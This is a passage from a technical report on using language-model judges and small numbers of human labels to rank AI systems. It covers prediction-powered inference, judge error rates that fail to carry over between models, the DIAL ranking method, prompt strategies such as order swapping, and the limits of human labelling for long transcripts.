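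A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor measure of how much it will help estimate a win rate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons. The study uses such verdicts to estimate the win rate of an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, which people preferred in about 76% of its 5,360 comparisons. A rule that always chose GPT-4-1106-Preview would therefore match people about 76% of the time, but it would add nothing to the estimate because its verdict never varies.

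Rankings based on few labels are also very uncertain. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference to rank models when only 5% of the items have known answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true one, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.89.

The sample also has to represent the comparisons the evaluator cares about. If people label only the shortest transcripts, the adjustment may not hold for long ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most versions of the method assume the evaluator chooses the pairs without looking at earlier results. An evaluator who uses those results to send people the closest contests needs a version designed for that.

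### Why error rates may not transfer

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves the expense of labelling new pairs for every comparison. Lee and colleagues show that the classical correction allows this, even if one team wins more often in the new comparisons than in the old ones, as long as the judge's chance of being right depends only on which work is better. Much of the evidence on length, style and self-preference suggests that this chance also depends on other things, and Ji and colleagues found that a judge's reliability varied greatly with the set of candidates.

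Suppose the evaluator measured the 80% and 70% accuracies on last year's teams. This year's team A writes more fluently, so the judge now picks correctly in 90% of comparisons where A's work is better, but only 60% where B's is better. If each team does better work in half the comparisons, the judge picks A in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of them. Correcting this with the old accuracies gives (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 70%. The true figure is 50%, so the correction increases the error from 15 points to 20.

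Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives Youden's J for each judge, calculated from how often it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
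|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In a simulation with a true gap of 5 points, this shared correction could also give a worse estimate than the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

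Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with the uncertainty in the difference between them. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since a small sample can miss a real one. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by using labels from the models under evaluation, but it therefore can't save money by reusing old labels. Fiedler's judges marked one answer at a time. When a judge compares two teams, the equivalent check is whether it picks A when A's work is better as reliably as it picks B when B's is better, and whether that holds for this pair of teams, not just earlier pairs.

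### DIAL: many judges and a few human comparisons

*DIAL* ranks many systems using many automatic verdicts and a small number of human ones. It works in four steps.

First, it uses the log-odds model to separate each judge's order effect from quality, as *BayesJudge* does, and gives each system a separate quality score for each judge. If the comparisons link all the systems, showing even one pair in both orders is enough in principle to separate the order effect from quality, though more swaps give a better estimate.

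Second, it combines the judges by looking for a shared set of scores that most of them follow, whether closely or weakly, and for patterns in how they disagree.

Third, *DIAL* fits the judges' shared scores to human comparisons. Ranking 20 systems from human votes alone means estimating 19 differences in quality. In its simplest form, *DIAL* assumes that people's scores are the judges' shared scores multiplied by a single number, so the human votes only have to determine that number. If this is true, the expected error is about 19 times smaller.

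This saving leaves the human votes with almost no effect on the order of the systems, because a single number can only widen or narrow the gaps between them or reverse the whole ranking. An adaptive version lets the human comparisons change the shared scores too. It sets the judges' weight by estimating which weight would best predict an unseen human vote.

Fourth, it calculates how much uncertainty the limited numbers of human and automatic votes add to the final scores. The formal guarantee applies when the evaluator fixes the weight in advance and the human scores follow the judges' shared pattern. In simulations, the intervals also worked well when the method set the weight automatically.

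The study collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. When nearly all the pairs appeared in only one order, and eight artificial judges chose purely by position, *DIAL* remained stable while methods that ignored order got worse. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 models to rank, its ranking agreed well with the held-out human ranking even with few human votes. A ranking from human votes alone could not be calculated reliably with fewer than 800 comparisons, because a model that wins or loses every comparison in a small sample has no finite score.

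With 800 or more human votes, the gains over the human-only ranking were modest. A simpler method, AtC, improved on that ranking by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's tau, a measure of how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. For 20 models, that is about two to five of the 190 pairs. *DIAL* was within 0.013 of AtC, and AtC was measurably better than *DIAL* only with 3,200 votes, the largest number tested.

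Like *BayesJudge*, *DIAL* assumes that each judge's order effect is the same on every task, which may not be true. It also pools all the human voters, and the researchers found groups of comparisons on which one shared set of scores didn't work. If every judge prefers long transcripts, that preference enters the shared scores, and only the adaptive version can correct it, given enough human votes.

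An engineer with just two teams gains little from the third step, because there is only one difference in quality to estimate and *DIAL* still has to estimate one number from the human votes. The method becomes useful when there are many designs to rank and too few labels to compare them all.

### What common remedies achieve

Many evaluators try to improve the judge itself by changing the prompt or running it more than once. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* compared nine such strategies, with judges run between April and June 2025. It used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, with human votes as the labels, and 200 of LLMBar's misleading pairs. Each cell in the table shows agreement with the labels, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar.

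| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap the order | Reason first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |
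| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |

The combined strategy asks for reasoning and scores on five criteria, then repeats the prompt with the order swapped. Like the plain swap, it records a tie when the two verdicts conflict. Using the five-criterion rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by only about −1 to +2 points, and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points.

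Swapping helped every judge slightly on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. Much of this difference comes from how ties are scored. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, but four of the judges did so on only 3% or 4% with the plain prompt. Swapping produced more ties, some of which matched the labels. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie there is a mistake. The same verdicts would therefore make swapping look harmful to an evaluator who has to name a winner and helpful to one who wants to know when two teams are equally good.

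Claude improved for a different reason. It already called as many ties as people did, but asking it to reason first cut its ties from 24% to 4% and raised its agreement on both benchmarks. Reasoning first was the safest strategy, since no judge did worse with it than with the plain prompt on either benchmark. It also reduced Claude's and Gemini Pro's preference for markdown. But it made GPT-4o favour longer answers, raising its length bias score from −0.04 to 0.26. No strategy reduced length bias in all the judges.

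The reasoning-first strategy takes one longer call to the judge, while swapping and the combined strategy each take two. With the combined strategy, Gemini Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude about $0.015. The cheaper judge also had slightly higher agreement, but the difference is only 6 pairs out of 400, and a sample this size can reliably detect only improvements of about 4 or 5 points. The models are also old, so their rankings may not hold for current ones, and the tie effect is likely to stay relevant longer than the advice about which judge to use.

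Disagreement between people limits how closely a judge can match their labels. Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed with each other on only 63% of MT-Bench verdicts, so a judge that agrees with experts on 71% may already be close to that limit.

### People as the standard for long transcripts

All these corrections treat the labels as the truth, or at least as the result the evaluator wants. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a set procedure has settled their disagreements. If team A is truly better in 70% of comparisons but labellers choose the wrong team at random 15% of the time, the labels will favour A in 64%. A perfect correction based on those labels would also give 64%, because it estimates what the labellers would say.

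Agreement between people depends partly on what they are judging. In the flight conversations, which averaged about five minutes, raters agreed with the others 84% of the time on how well the agent handled the task and 87% on how human it sounded. Both figures exclude pairs on which the raters tied, which makes agreement look higher. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two experts agreed on the quality of research proposals only 57% of the time. Readers of Singh and colleagues' stories agreed little more than they would by chance.

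Averaging several readers' scores makes them more reliable. If one reader's score has a reliability of 0.2, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.43, and the average of ten about 0.71. In the story study, the three readers' average scores showed clear differences in structure between the two ways of giving instructions, although the readers often disagreed about individual stories. But if all the readers share a taste for confident writing, averaging won't remove it, and the same is true for a panel of judges.

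For long transcripts, the main limit on human labelling may be time. At 250 words a minute, reading two 15,000-word transcripts takes two hours. Labelling 200 pairs would take one reader 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and three readers 1,200 hours in total. People who read for that long probably start to skim, rely on the final summary or choose the team that appears to have done more. Evaluators worry that language-model judges take the same shortcuts, and correcting a judge to match such labels would make its verdicts reflect them.

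None of these studies measures how quickly that happens, but people can stop paying attention even on short texts. In the small human check in *Judging the Judges*, one volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, with the highest possible confidence each time. The researchers could spot the problem because they had randomised which version came first, and they excluded these answers. A reader who skims and picks plausible winners would be much harder to detect. The two remaining annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

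An evaluator can make the work easier by asking people smaller questions. A reader can check in a few minutes whether the log at a certain time supports team A's claim, or whether anyone answered team B's objection. Showing some pairs twice, days apart and in the opposite order, would reveal how often readers contradict themselves. A few pairs with planted errors would show whether they are still reading carefully. Someone still has to read a random sample of complete transcripts, including the longest, because small questions can miss a flaw nobody thought to ask about.

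The CANDOR study asked the participants in each conversation instead of outside readers. Agents' reports on their own discussions wouldn't be an independent standard, but the engineer who uses their work can provide one. If moving the backup job stops the nightly crashes, the engineer can tell which diagnosis was right without anyone reading 30,000 words. The engineer can't tell from this which team reasoned better, or choose between the teams if both blamed the backup job.
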